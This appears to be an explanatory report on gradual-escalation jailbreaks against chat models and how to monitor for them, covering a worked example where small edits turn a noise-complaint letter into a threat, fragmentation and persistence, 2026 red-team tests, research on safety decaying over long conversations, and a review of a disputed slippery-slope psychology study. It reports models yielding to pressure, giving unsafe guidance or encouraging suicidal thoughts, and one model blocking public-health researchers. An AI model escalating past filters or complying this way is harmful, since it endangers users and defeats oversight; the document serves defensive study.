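# Why Gradual Escalation Defeats AI Refusal Policies, and How to Monitor for It

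## Refusal policies, safety monitors and gradual escalation

A refusal policy is the set of rules that determine which requests an AI model declines. The companies behind chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini train some of these rules into the model and enforce others with separate software. These rules work best when a user asks for prohibited content outright. In gradual escalation, the conversation moves toward that content in steps that each look acceptable, until the model writes something it would have declined to write at the start.

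Safety monitors are programs that check for policy failures while people use a model. Some check a single message, while others check the whole conversation or keep a running total of suspicious signs over many days. In this report, a turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a session is one conversation from first message to last. One account may have many sessions.

### What the model receives with each message

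A chat model keeps no memory between messages. When a user sends a fifth message, the application gives the model a single text containing the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the four earlier messages and the model's replies, and the new message. The model generates its answer from this text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For the sixth message, the application sends everything again, now one turn longer. The model can only take in a limited amount of text, called the context window, and when a conversation outgrows it, the application drops or summarizes the oldest part. Some products also copy notes from past sessions into new ones.

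A model's reply to an eighth message depends on the seven messages before it and on the model's own seven answers, and if it has gone along with the user so far, it tends to be more likely to do so again. The user wrote much of that conversation, but Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) point out in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* that systems typically treat earlier messages as trusted context. Many of the filters around the model check only the latest exchange, without the earlier messages that shaped the answer.

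### Where refusals come from

Most refusals come from training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer, so the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. A refusal is the most likely output for a certain kind of input, not the result of checking a list of forbidden topics, so wording and context can change whether the model refuses. According to Mishra and colleagues, this training shapes refusals largely at the level of the single turn.

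Operators add their own instructions in the system prompt. For example, a bank might instruct its assistant to decline any request unrelated to banking. The model receives these instructions as text and, as with any other text, can give them too little weight.

The remaining layer is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels messages or replies as harmless or harmful. The application blocks those labeled harmful. Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known example, labels both users' messages and the assistant's replies.

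A classifier usually produces a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the estimated risk of harm. The operator chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it raises an alarm. If the threshold is 0.8, a message that scores 0.79 passes just as one that scores 0.01 does. If the system keeps no record of scores, the 0.79 has no effect on how it handles the next message.

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also stops more innocent people. If 1% of harmless messages trigger a false alarm and the errors are independent, about 8% of harmless eight-message sessions will trigger at least one. Strictness has already hindered legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

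### A letter to a neighbour

Someone asks a chat model for help with a letter to a neighbour who plays loud music at night. The first message asks for a polite complaint. The second asks the model to add the dates and hours of the noise, and the third asks for a firmer tone because an earlier letter achieved nothing. The fourth asks the model to remove the offer to talk things over. The fifth asks for a line saying that the writer knows when the neighbour comes home and that he lives alone, supposedly to show careful record-keeping. The sixth asks the model to remove the references to the landlord and the council, and the seventh asks for a deadline. The eighth asks for a closing sentence that leaves open what will happen after the deadline.

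Each time, the model returns only the lines it has changed. The user pastes them together, and the finished letter tells a man who lives alone that somebody knows when he gets home, gives him until Friday, and mentions no lawful step that might follow. Most people would read that as a threat. If the user had asked for a threatening letter in the first message, the model would probably have declined.

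Taken by itself, the eighth message is a request for a closing sentence in a letter with a deadline, and landlords and schools send such letters every day. A filter that sees only this exchange has little to go on. (If the model reprinted the full letter every time, the last reply would contain the entire threat, and a classifier that scored replies might well catch it.)

### A formal definition

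Mishra and colleagues give a definition that fits the letter. They treat a session *S* as a sequence of turns *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ. A function *g* assigns each turn a risk score between 0 and 1 from that turn alone, and *τ* is the message threshold. The label *y*(*S*) is 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy and 0 if it does not. The failure occurs when

*y*(*S*) = 1 and max *g*(*tᵢ*) < *τ*.

Under the first two conditions, the session breaks the policy even though every turn scores below the threshold. The third condition is that some other scoring function, with access to the earlier turns, must reach a session threshold *θ* at some point. This restricts the definition to harm that a monitor could in principle detect from the conversation. If a user takes innocent answers and completes the harmful part with a library book, the transcript may contain no sign of the harm, in which case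 the definition doesn't cover it.

The definition depends on the classifier and the threshold *τ*. A session that passes one company's filter may contain a turn that another company's filter would have stopped, in which case only the first company has this problem. If *τ* is set low enough, no session meets the definition, but the filter also flags many ordinary letters.

The two conditions in the formula also cover more than gradual escalation. Mishra and colleagues call the whole class Conversational Risk Accumulation. It includes, for example, combining harmless facts until they identify a person and planting false instructions in the chat history. Escalation also requires a rise in severity. Let *h*(*i*) be how close turn *i*, read in context, comes to the prohibited result, measured on a scale that stays fixed throughout the conversation. In gradual escalation, *h* climbs, but each difference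 *h*(*i*) − *h*(*i* − 1) is small. Anyone who compares each turn only with the previous one sees only these small differences. They add up to *h*(*n*) − *h*(1), and seeing that total rise requires comparing the last turn with a fixed reference.

### Fragmentation, persistence and changes of topic

Fragmentation means splitting a prohibited task into harmless-looking parts and combining the answers later. Every turn again scores low, so the formula above holds, but no part is worse than any other. A practical way to tell fragmentation from escalation is to imagine the messages in a different order. Someone who has split a task into eight independent questions can ask them in any order, or from eight different accounts, and still combine the answers. The requests in the letter to the neighbour can't be reordered this way, because the later ones rely on the earlier ones.

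Persistence is repeating or rewording the same request after a refusal. Each attempt may look harmful on its own, so a per-message classifier has a new chance to catch the request every time. Persistence can still work because a small chance of compliance adds up over many attempts. If a model complies with a prohibited request 2% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, even if the requests never escalate.

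An ordinary change of topic can move a conversation much further from its first message than escalation does. A session that begins with a soup recipe and ends with a tax return raises no policy issue, so *y*(*S*) = 0. Distance from the first message alone is therefore poor evidence of harm. This is a problem for monitors because people often change topic.

### Planned escalation and drift

The definition of gradual escalation doesn't depend on intent. One user may plan all eight messages about the letter in advance, knowing that the model would refuse a direct request. Another may start out tired of the noise and grow angrier as the letter gets harsher, without ever deciding to threaten anyone. The model can also contribute to the escalation, since chat models often end a reply by offering a next step, such as making the letter firmer.

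Mishra and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use "behavioural conditioning" for cases where users keep reframing and escalating a restricted request until the model's answers soften, and "intent drift" for a session whose goal moves from harmless to harmful through small, locally reasonable steps. The distinction is sound, but a monitor will often be unable to apply it, because planned and unplanned sessions can produce identical transcripts. This hardly matters for detection, since the resulting harm is the same, but it matters a good deal for what the company then does to the user.

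### Tests of commercial chatbots in 2026

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government on behalf of Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four produced information that GAO judged feasible for planning an attack, each in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards activated, with responses that included denials, removals of information and account suspensions, but the investigators got around them.

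These were not specifically tests of gradual escalation. GAO has withheld the details of its methods, describing them only as "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". Anthropic's reply suggests that the investigators used a false pretext. As summarized in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), the company did not dispute that a determined tester can extract harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The investigators were probably persistent too. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that their prepared prompts failed on all four platforms, and that they then improvised follow-ups from the answers they got. They may also have used escalation, but nothing published separates its effect from that of the other techniques.

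The test was also small. Investigators ran it once per platform and did not disclose which platform produced which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Four successes in four attempts are limited evidence that the approach works reliably, since one that works half the time would succeed in all four attempts one time in sixteen. The result does show that an early refusal does not determine how a conversation will end.

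Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the companies' strongest objection, that there was no control group to show whether a search engine would have yielded the same material. GAO concedes that the information was not new but says the danger lies in speed, because the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Without a control group, that comparison rests on GAO's judgment. Mascaro reports that Google also said the tests involved earlier models, and all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their safeguards.

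OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and, by Brinsa's account of its letter to GAO, found that three fell short of its current policy. More than 99% of the replies therefore pass when graded individually, yet GAO judged that the test as a whole had yielded a viable plan. This illustrates the gap between judging turns and judging sessions, but it doesn't fully fit the formal definition, which requires every turn to look acceptable. Three replies failed, and they may have accounted for much of the harm. Timing was also a weakness, since one company locked GAO's account only after its chatbot had supplied the information, according to Raw Story.

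Tests by the network equipment company Cisco, which became public in July 2026, used gradual escalation. Its researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions, according to Constantin, who cites the Wall Street Journal. *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* (Vivek, 2026) refers to "persistent conversations", which in this report's terms would suggest repetition rather than gradual steering. The result shows that a handful of turns can be enough, but "within five turns" describes only how fast the approach worked, so we can't infer a success rate from it.

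The 88% success rate in the headline of Constantin's article probably comes from an earlier Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026), *Proprietary Problems*, dated 27 May. They compared single-prompt attacks with attacks over several turns and concluded that single-prompt results alone may be an insufficient basis for safety decisions. The study used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks spread over 1,456 conversations. Across 15 models, the success rate ranged from 2% to 65% for single prompts and from 8% to 88% over several turns, according to Geller, in *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim*. But SiliconANGLE (2026) lists incremental escalation as one of five families of strategy, which also include role-play and splitting and reassembling information. The 88% therefore mixes escalation with fragmentation and false pretexts, and it would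 be a mistake to cite it as the success rate of escalation alone.

More turns did not always help the attacker. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 34.1% of the single prompts succeeded but only 7.9% of the multi-turn attacks did, SiliconANGLE reports. Settings also made a large difference. The multi-turn success rate against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when the testers turned on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering.

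## Why a model's refusals weaken as a conversation goes on

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

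Several tests have since measured the decline. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies to a simulated hostile user fell from nearly all at the start to roughly 45% at turn 11. The decline began around the third or fourth turn and continued more slowly in conversations that ran to 101 turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) covered 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves. Replies gave unsafe medical guidance 26.4% of the time in the first turn, 63.0% in the second and 53.1% in the third. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese-language models, the median safety score dropped from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then 5.5 over three turns.

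These are test conversations on sensitive subjects, so we can't use them to estimate how often models fail in everyday use. But they show that the decline starts early, since 53.7% of the *TAF-MED* conversations that began with a safe reply turned unsafe at the second reply. A cause that takes dozens of turns to act can therefore explain only part of the problem.

### The model's own earlier answers

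A chat model continues a text that includes its own past answers, and in ordinary text a speaker who has agreed to seven requests will usually agree to the eighth. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, call this tendency to keep complying "contextual momentum" and build a defense around it, but they assume it without measuring it separately.

The best evidence comes from the very long conversations. After 30 to 40 turns, about half or more of the simulated user's messages were harmless for much of the rest of the conversation. The assistant's replies remained less safe than the user's messages and got worse near the end. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have recovered, so something earlier in the conversation was probably making them less safe. It may have been the model's own unsafe answers or the user's earlier messages. To separate the two, someone would have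 to replace the model's past answers with refusals and leave the user's messages unchanged. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* cautions that the result doesn't show that accumulated context is the only cause.

Early refusals don't seem to last as well as early compliance does, though they would if models simply tended to carry on as they had begun. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested models on medical exam questions, presenting the answer options either all at once or over several exchanges. Spreading them out lowered accuracy by an average of 16.4 percentage points and abstention, where the model declines to choose an answer, by 32.4 points. This suggests that "no" is harder for a model to maintain than "yes", although declining to answer an exam question isn't the same as refusing a harmful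 request. Part of the reason may be that models give in to users. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) summarizes 2025 work by Hong and colleagues, which found that models often adopt the user's view under sustained pressure.

A model can also return to safe answers after giving an unsafe one. This happened in some *TAF-MED* conversations, where the unsafe share fell by about ten percentage points between the second and third replies, though by then the user already had the unsafe guidance. The process therefore resembles human habituation only loosely, since the model has every earlier message in its context each time it answers.

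### Safety training on short exchanges

If safety training consists mostly of single requests and short exchanges, a model learns to refuse inputs that look like those. By the twentieth turn, a prohibited request may be one line among several thousand words of friendly cooperation, so the whole input no longer resembles those the model was trained to refuse. This explanation fits the observation by Mishra and colleagues that training shapes refusals largely at the level of the single turn. It also fits OpenAI's 2025 statement, although the company described the weakening without explaining it and did not say what share of its training data consisted of long conversations.

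A later OpenAI case offers better support, because the company changed the training and saw the behavior change. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that works alone for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. After OpenAI trained the model specifically for this problem, it stayed aligned through longer runs, so the original training had probably left a gap. But this model was carrying out tasks on a computer, with nobody pushing it toward harm, and OpenAI published no figures for the improvement.

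Long conversations cause problems beyond weaker refusals. According to *EUDAIMONIA*, Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that task performance drops by 39% on average when the instructions arrive over several turns. A model that loses track of what the user asked for five messages earlier may lose track of a safety rule in much the same way.

Further training can make the problem worse. The medical-specialist models in *JMedEthicBench* scored below 4.0 by the third turn, well under the overall median. *JMedEthicBench* tentatively suggests that specialized training introduced new weaknesses. A shortage of long conversations in training can't explain the whole decline, because the decline has already started by the second turn. The early part must have a cause that can act almost immediately.

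### How context changes the meaning of a request

Models have to read requests in context. The question "How do I kill it?" is harmless after ten messages about a frozen computer program and alarming after ten about a neighbour's dog. A model that ignored the earlier messages would either refuse the programmer or help with the dog. But reading in context also means that earlier messages can make a request seem innocent when it would otherwise look bad. In the letter to the neighbour, the model reads every new demand as part of the noise complaint that began the conversation.

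*Useless but Safe?* (2026) measured what happens when users explain themselves after a model has held back. Models that had refused outright became much more useful once the user clarified a harmless purpose. But each clarification also made the conversation slightly less safe, and conversations that opened with a firm refusal ended up about as harmful as the others. The safety of the first reply still predicted the safety of the whole conversation in a statistical analysis, but a safe first reply offered little protection.

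A little context doesn't necessarily hide a harmful request from the model. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tracked an internal signal associated with refusal, similar to those some monitors use. The signal switched on for 93.0% of harmful prompts sent alone and for 89.5% of the same prompts sent after one harmless exchange on a related topic, a small drop. But the harmful prompts in this test were equally blunt in both cases. In gradual escalation, the last request is often mild when read alone, so the model may never receive the kind of request that triggers the signal.

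Context can also help a model respond safely, because earlier signs of distress or hostility can show that an otherwise ordinary question needs care. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to make that connection. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The company gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

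### Drift from the trained character

Developers train a chat model to play the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. If the model drifts out of that character, it may also stop refusing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts that Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds in 2024, when they had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They prompted three models that anyone can download and inspect (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles each, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. For each model, they then subtracted the average across roles from the average for its normal behavior to get a direction in the space of activations, which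 they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

Next, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their default when helping with coding or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though the simulated users weren't trying to get around any safeguards. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

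The drift was less gradual than the word suggests. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, and less on where the model was before. On this account, conversations cause drift by leading people to write the sort of message that pulls the model away from its character, and a run of ordinary questions ought to bring it back. But in the very long conversations described earlier, replies stayed unsafe after the user's messages had improved, so character drift alone probably doesn't explain those cases.

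The link between drift and harm is moderate. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues assigned the model a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the model's default character, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounted for only roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The choice of role also mattered. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default character, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Because the conversations had only two turns and used assigned roles, they are indirect evidence about slow drift.

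An intervention by the same researchers gives better evidence that drift is a cause. They set a minimum position on the axis and, whenever the activations fell below it, moved them back up to it. Harmful responses to prompts that assign a malicious role fell by nearly 60%, without a loss of performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. Correcting drift shouldn't have helped this much if drift were only a side effect.

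### A formula for the tipping point

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, have tried to calculate when a model's output will turn from good to bad. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they derived a formula for a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier text when a model chooses its next token. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), they extended the formula to complete models as an approximation.

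The formula represents text as vectors, or lists of numbers. *B* stands for typical good output, *D* for typical bad output, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on for the pieces of the conversation so far. The dot product of two vectors, written *P*·*B*, is large when they are long and point the same way. *T* is a scaling constant. The number of good outputs before the first bad one is then

*N* = Σ (*Pᵢ*·*B* − *Pᵢ*·*D*) exp(*Pᵢ*·*B*/*T*) ÷ [(*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) exp(*B*·*B*/*T*)],

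rounded up to a whole number. The top line measures the lead that the conversation so far gives to good output over bad. The bottom line measures how much of that lead each further good output uses up. If the lead is already negative, bad output comes at once. The bottom line has to be positive for delayed tipping, which means that good output must, oddly, align more strongly with *D* than with itself. Where that isn't so, good output can sustain itself indefinitely.

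Johnson and Huo illustrate this with small two-dimensional vectors, with *T* set to 1. Two neutral pieces of text give good output a lead of 0.303. Each good output reduces the lead by 0.152, so the model tips after two. If the conversation also contains two pieces that lean toward the bad output, the lead shrinks to 0.021 and the model tips after one. If those two pieces lean toward the good output instead, the lead rises to 0.507 and the model tips after four. In each case the output looks fine until the lead is gone, so someone reading only the replies would get no warning.

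The evidence so far comes from small models. Johnson and Huo tested six, with 124 million to 410 million parameters, on 18 combinations of model and prompt, and report that the formula was right in 16. Always predicting immediate tipping would have been right in 13. Both errors involved negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" contains the vocabulary of the false claim, and the formula misclassified it as that claim. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reports that a version of the work appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026. That version covers seven models from three companies, and the prediction matched the model's behavior in 18 of 19 cases of switching, according to *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Российская газета.

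A more serious limitation is that the models in the 2026 preprint, such as GPT-2, were never trained to refuse anything. The tests track whether a model switches from saying that the Earth is round to saying that it is flat, which is quite different from a refusal giving way under escalation. For larger models, Johnson and Huo point to a study of ChatGPT-4o that found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses. They consider its pattern compatible with their formula, but they couldn't check this against the model's internal vectors. A follow-up paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), again took its internal measurements from GPT-2. Johnson and Huo also accept that safety training can remove the condition for tipping on a given subject, although they expect new subjects or hostile prompts to restore it. For now, the formula is a plausible account of how a long run of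 good answers can end abruptly, but not a sound basis for forecasting when a current chat model will fail.

### Are extra attempts enough to explain it?

A long conversation also gives the user more chances to get a prohibited request answered. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time. The probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one succeeds about 40% of the time. A tester who compared one prompt with a ten-turn conversation could report a jump in the success rate from 5% to 40% even if the model's refusals hadn't weakened.

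In much of the research on multi-turn attacks, it is hard to tell why one method beats another. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that the gain may come from better prompts, better decisions about how to proceed, or a larger search budget. Published methods usually combine these factors.

The failure rate at each turn helps tell the explanations apart. If only extra attempts mattered, that rate would stay flat while the running total rose. In *TAF-MED*, the rate more than doubled between the first reply and the second. The running total was also higher than extra attempts alone would produce. Three independent attempts at the first-turn rate of 26.4% would produce at least one unsafe reply in about 60% of conversations, but the actual figure was 71.6%. The true gap is probably wider, because attempts are rarely independent. A model that handles a case safely once is more likely to do so again,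 which lowers the expected total below 60%.

The follow-up messages in this calculation differed from the first, so they may have been harder to handle regardless of what came before. Comparing conversations of similar length is a fairer test. In *SoK*, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) found that at similar length, escalation succeeded more often than persistence on all four models they compared, and that persistence did barely better than asking directly.

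If repeating a request hardly helps, the 40% in the example above overstates what ten attempts achieve within one conversation. The example still shows why headline figures that compare a single prompt with a whole conversation can mislead. Longer attacks also don't always work better, as Cisco's result for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite showed. So extra attempts probably inflate many published multi-turn results, but they don't explain why replies become less safe from one turn to the next.

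### Results for newer models

Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes on a new model's abilities and risks, show little change in how its models handle long conversations. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported performance similar to earlier models, with some regressions in discussions of suicide and self-harm that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely addressed. It rated Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 overall, and in July it found Claude Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. Similar scores can hide some progress, because Anthropic updated part of its multi-turn testing for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats.

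In the card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model was about as safe as Mythos 5 over several turns, but somewhat more likely than recent Claude models to respond badly to a single harmful request. Single-turn and multi-turn safety can evidently change independently, so a developer that tests only one won't learn much about the other.

OpenAI reports clearer gains. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), responses that fell short of the desired behavior dropped by 65% to 80% after the company updated ChatGPT with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI also put the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%, according to The Decoder. Two months earlier, the company had conceded that its safeguards could degrade in such conversations.

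In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including severe cases where the risk "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". That nearly describes gradual escalation, but the safety overview gives no figure for it. OpenAI does report that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't say how many of those attempts ran over several turns. Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 59% of the time, though the real figure is lower because attempts aren't independent.

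These are all the companies' own tests, and each company uses different ones, so we can't use them to rank Anthropic against OpenAI. When several companies' models are tested on the same conversations, the results vary widely. Among *TAF-MED* conversations that started safely, Grok 4.3 had the lowest share that later turned unsafe, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%. More capable models aren't reliably more resistant either. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, they were the best at keeping a correct answer under pressure, but their abstention worsened the most, partly because the smaller models were already poor at it.

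## Whether people overlook wrongdoing that grows in small steps

A model that gives in to gradual escalation may seem like a person who would object to a sudden wrong but gets used to one that grows slowly. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported four experiments that seemed to show this pattern in people, but the finding is no longer reliable because a later replication failed and Bazerman has withdrawn his support for the paper. The experiments are still worth examining because the proposed mechanism could also operate in some AI systems.

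### The jar experiments

The 76 participants in Study 1, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. Each photograph came with an estimate of the money in the jar, which they had to approve or reject. To approve it, they signed a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the true amount.

The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in the eleventh. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then judged the same six inflated estimates. The group that saw the gradual rise approved 52% of them, and the group that saw the jump approved 24%.

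Gino and Bazerman designed the payments to resemble an auditor's conflict of interest. Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one round in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved an estimate that was more than 10% off. A participant who knowingly approved a $14 estimate that was this far off would earn 56 cents and lose an average of 50 cents in fines, for a net gain of only 6 cents.

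The other studies varied the task to test different explanations.

| Study | Participants | What approvers were paid for | Approved after gradual rise | Approved after sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Approving, with a risk of a fine | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Taking part (flat fee) | 31% | 16% |
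| 4 | 65 | Judging the estimate correctly | 19% | 3% |

In Study 4, participants earned $1 for each correct judgment, so they had no reason to approve a false estimate. They approved far fewer, but the gap between the groups remained.

In Study 2, participants judged only the first two inflated estimates and then estimated the contents of the jar themselves. Their estimates averaged $11.14 after the gradual rise and $10.23 after the jump, so the gradual rise seems to have changed what people believed. But a change in belief can't be the whole explanation, because $14 is still 26% more than $11.14, and a typical participant in the gradual group would have had to reject the $14 estimates even based on their own estimate.

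In Study 3, Gino and Bazerman looked for signs that participants had failed to notice the wrongdoing. The gradual group took 5.63 seconds per decision, and the other group took 7.38. Participants also completed twelve word fragments, such as "F R _ _ _", which can become "fraud" or "fresh". The gradual group averaged 0.96 words related to unethical behavior, and the other group averaged 1.34. Gino and Bazerman took these results as evidence that gradual wrongdoing partly escapes conscious attention. The response times only weakly support this, because a sudden 40% jump is surprising and people tend to slow down when surprised.

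### The moving benchmark

Gino and Bazerman explained their results with what earlier researchers called the induction mechanism. People judge a new action by comparing it with past ones, so if last year's accounts were acceptable, slightly worse accounts this year seem acceptable too, and those become the benchmark for next year's.

In a simple model that isn't in the paper, the observer rejects any estimate more than $1 above a benchmark. If the benchmark stays at $10, the observer starts rejecting in the fourth round, when the estimate reaches $11.21. But if the benchmark is always the previous estimate, the difference never reaches 50 cents, and the observer approves every estimate up to $14.

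Most people would probably fall somewhere in between and move their benchmark part of the way toward each new estimate:

*bᵢ*₊₁ = *bᵢ* + *λ*(*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*),

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. If the estimates rise by *s* per round, the gap between estimate and benchmark approaches *s*/*λ*. With *s* at 40 cents and *λ* at 0.5, the gap levels off at 80 cents and the observer never objects. With *λ* at 0.2, it heads toward $2 and passes $1 in the fifth round, only one round later than with a fixed benchmark. Small steps therefore get past an observer only if the benchmark moves quickly enough to keep up with them.

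The model also predicts that people will slowly come to accept a sudden jump. In Study 1, approval in the sudden-jump group rose from 3% in the eleventh round to 37% in the sixteenth. The paper suggests that participants either adapted to the inflated estimates or began to doubt their own judgment.

The model also doesn't explain why the gradual group approved only 26% of the estimates in the eleventh round but 61% in the twelfth, when the two estimates were $14.02 and $14.01. For this group, the eleventh round was another step of about 40 cents, so a moving benchmark gives no reason for approval to be so low there. The same pattern appeared in Studies 2 and 3. Perhaps the jar looked emptier in that round's photograph.

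A more basic problem with the design is that, by the eleventh round, the gradual group had already seen seven estimates that broke the 10% limit, while the other group had seen none. That exposure alone may have made the gradual group more lenient, whether or not the estimates rose gradually. A third group whose estimates jumped to $14 in the fourth round would have helped separate the two explanations.

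### The failed replication

Bazerman later took part in a direct replication of one representative study from the paper. It repeated the original procedure as closely as possible and did not confirm the original result. He announced this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Gino describe the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them.

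In his statement, he leaves the details to a separate account and doesn't specify the sample size, the approval rates or which of the four studies the team repeated. "Did not confirm" could mean that the effect disappeared or that it was too small to distinguish from chance. FORRT's *Failed replications*, a list kept by a network that promotes reproducible research, also includes one failed attempt to replicate the paper. This is probably the same replication, so it shouldn't count as a second failure.

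There are good reasons to take this failed replication seriously, though a single one doesn't always overturn a finding. The original groups were small, with 38 people each in Study 1. Bazerman also had a personal stake in the result holding up, so his change of mind carries some weight. According to his answers on Many Co-Authors, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman never had access to the raw data and doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the published results, so he can't go back and see what went wrong.

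The published statistics also contain an error. The main test in Study 2 lists 200 observations, but 74 people each judged two estimates, which makes only 148. The reported chi-squared value (a measure of how far the difference between groups exceeds what chance would produce) is 24.10, which is the result of entering the percentages, 43 and 12, as if they were counts out of 100. The correct value is about 18, which would still be a strong result. The error therefore doesn't explain the failed replication, but it shows that nobody checked the numbers carefully.

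People may well overlook wrongdoing that grows gradually, but the jar experiments can't be used as evidence for it. The failed replication doesn't prove that people notice it, either.

### Gino's dispute with Harvard

Gino is also at the center of a research misconduct case that doesn't involve the jar paper. Data Colada, a blog that examines questionable research, reported suspected fraud in four studies published between 2012 and 2020, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Harvard Professor Under Scrutiny for Alleged Data Fraud*.

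A Harvard committee delivered its findings in March 2023 (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023, *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*). According to The Atlantic, the committee concluded that Gino had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in four papers. Gino denies any wrongdoing. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure*).

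Gino sued Harvard in 2023. On 2 November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims, so they will not go to trial (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). The judge stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct.

*Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that Gino asked the judge later that month to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. Harvard is still pursuing a counterclaim for defamation, alleging that she gave the university a falsified dataset to rebut the accusations. The reason to set the 2009 paper aside is the failed replication, since none of this establishes that anyone falsified the jar data.

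### Small steps in one's own misconduct

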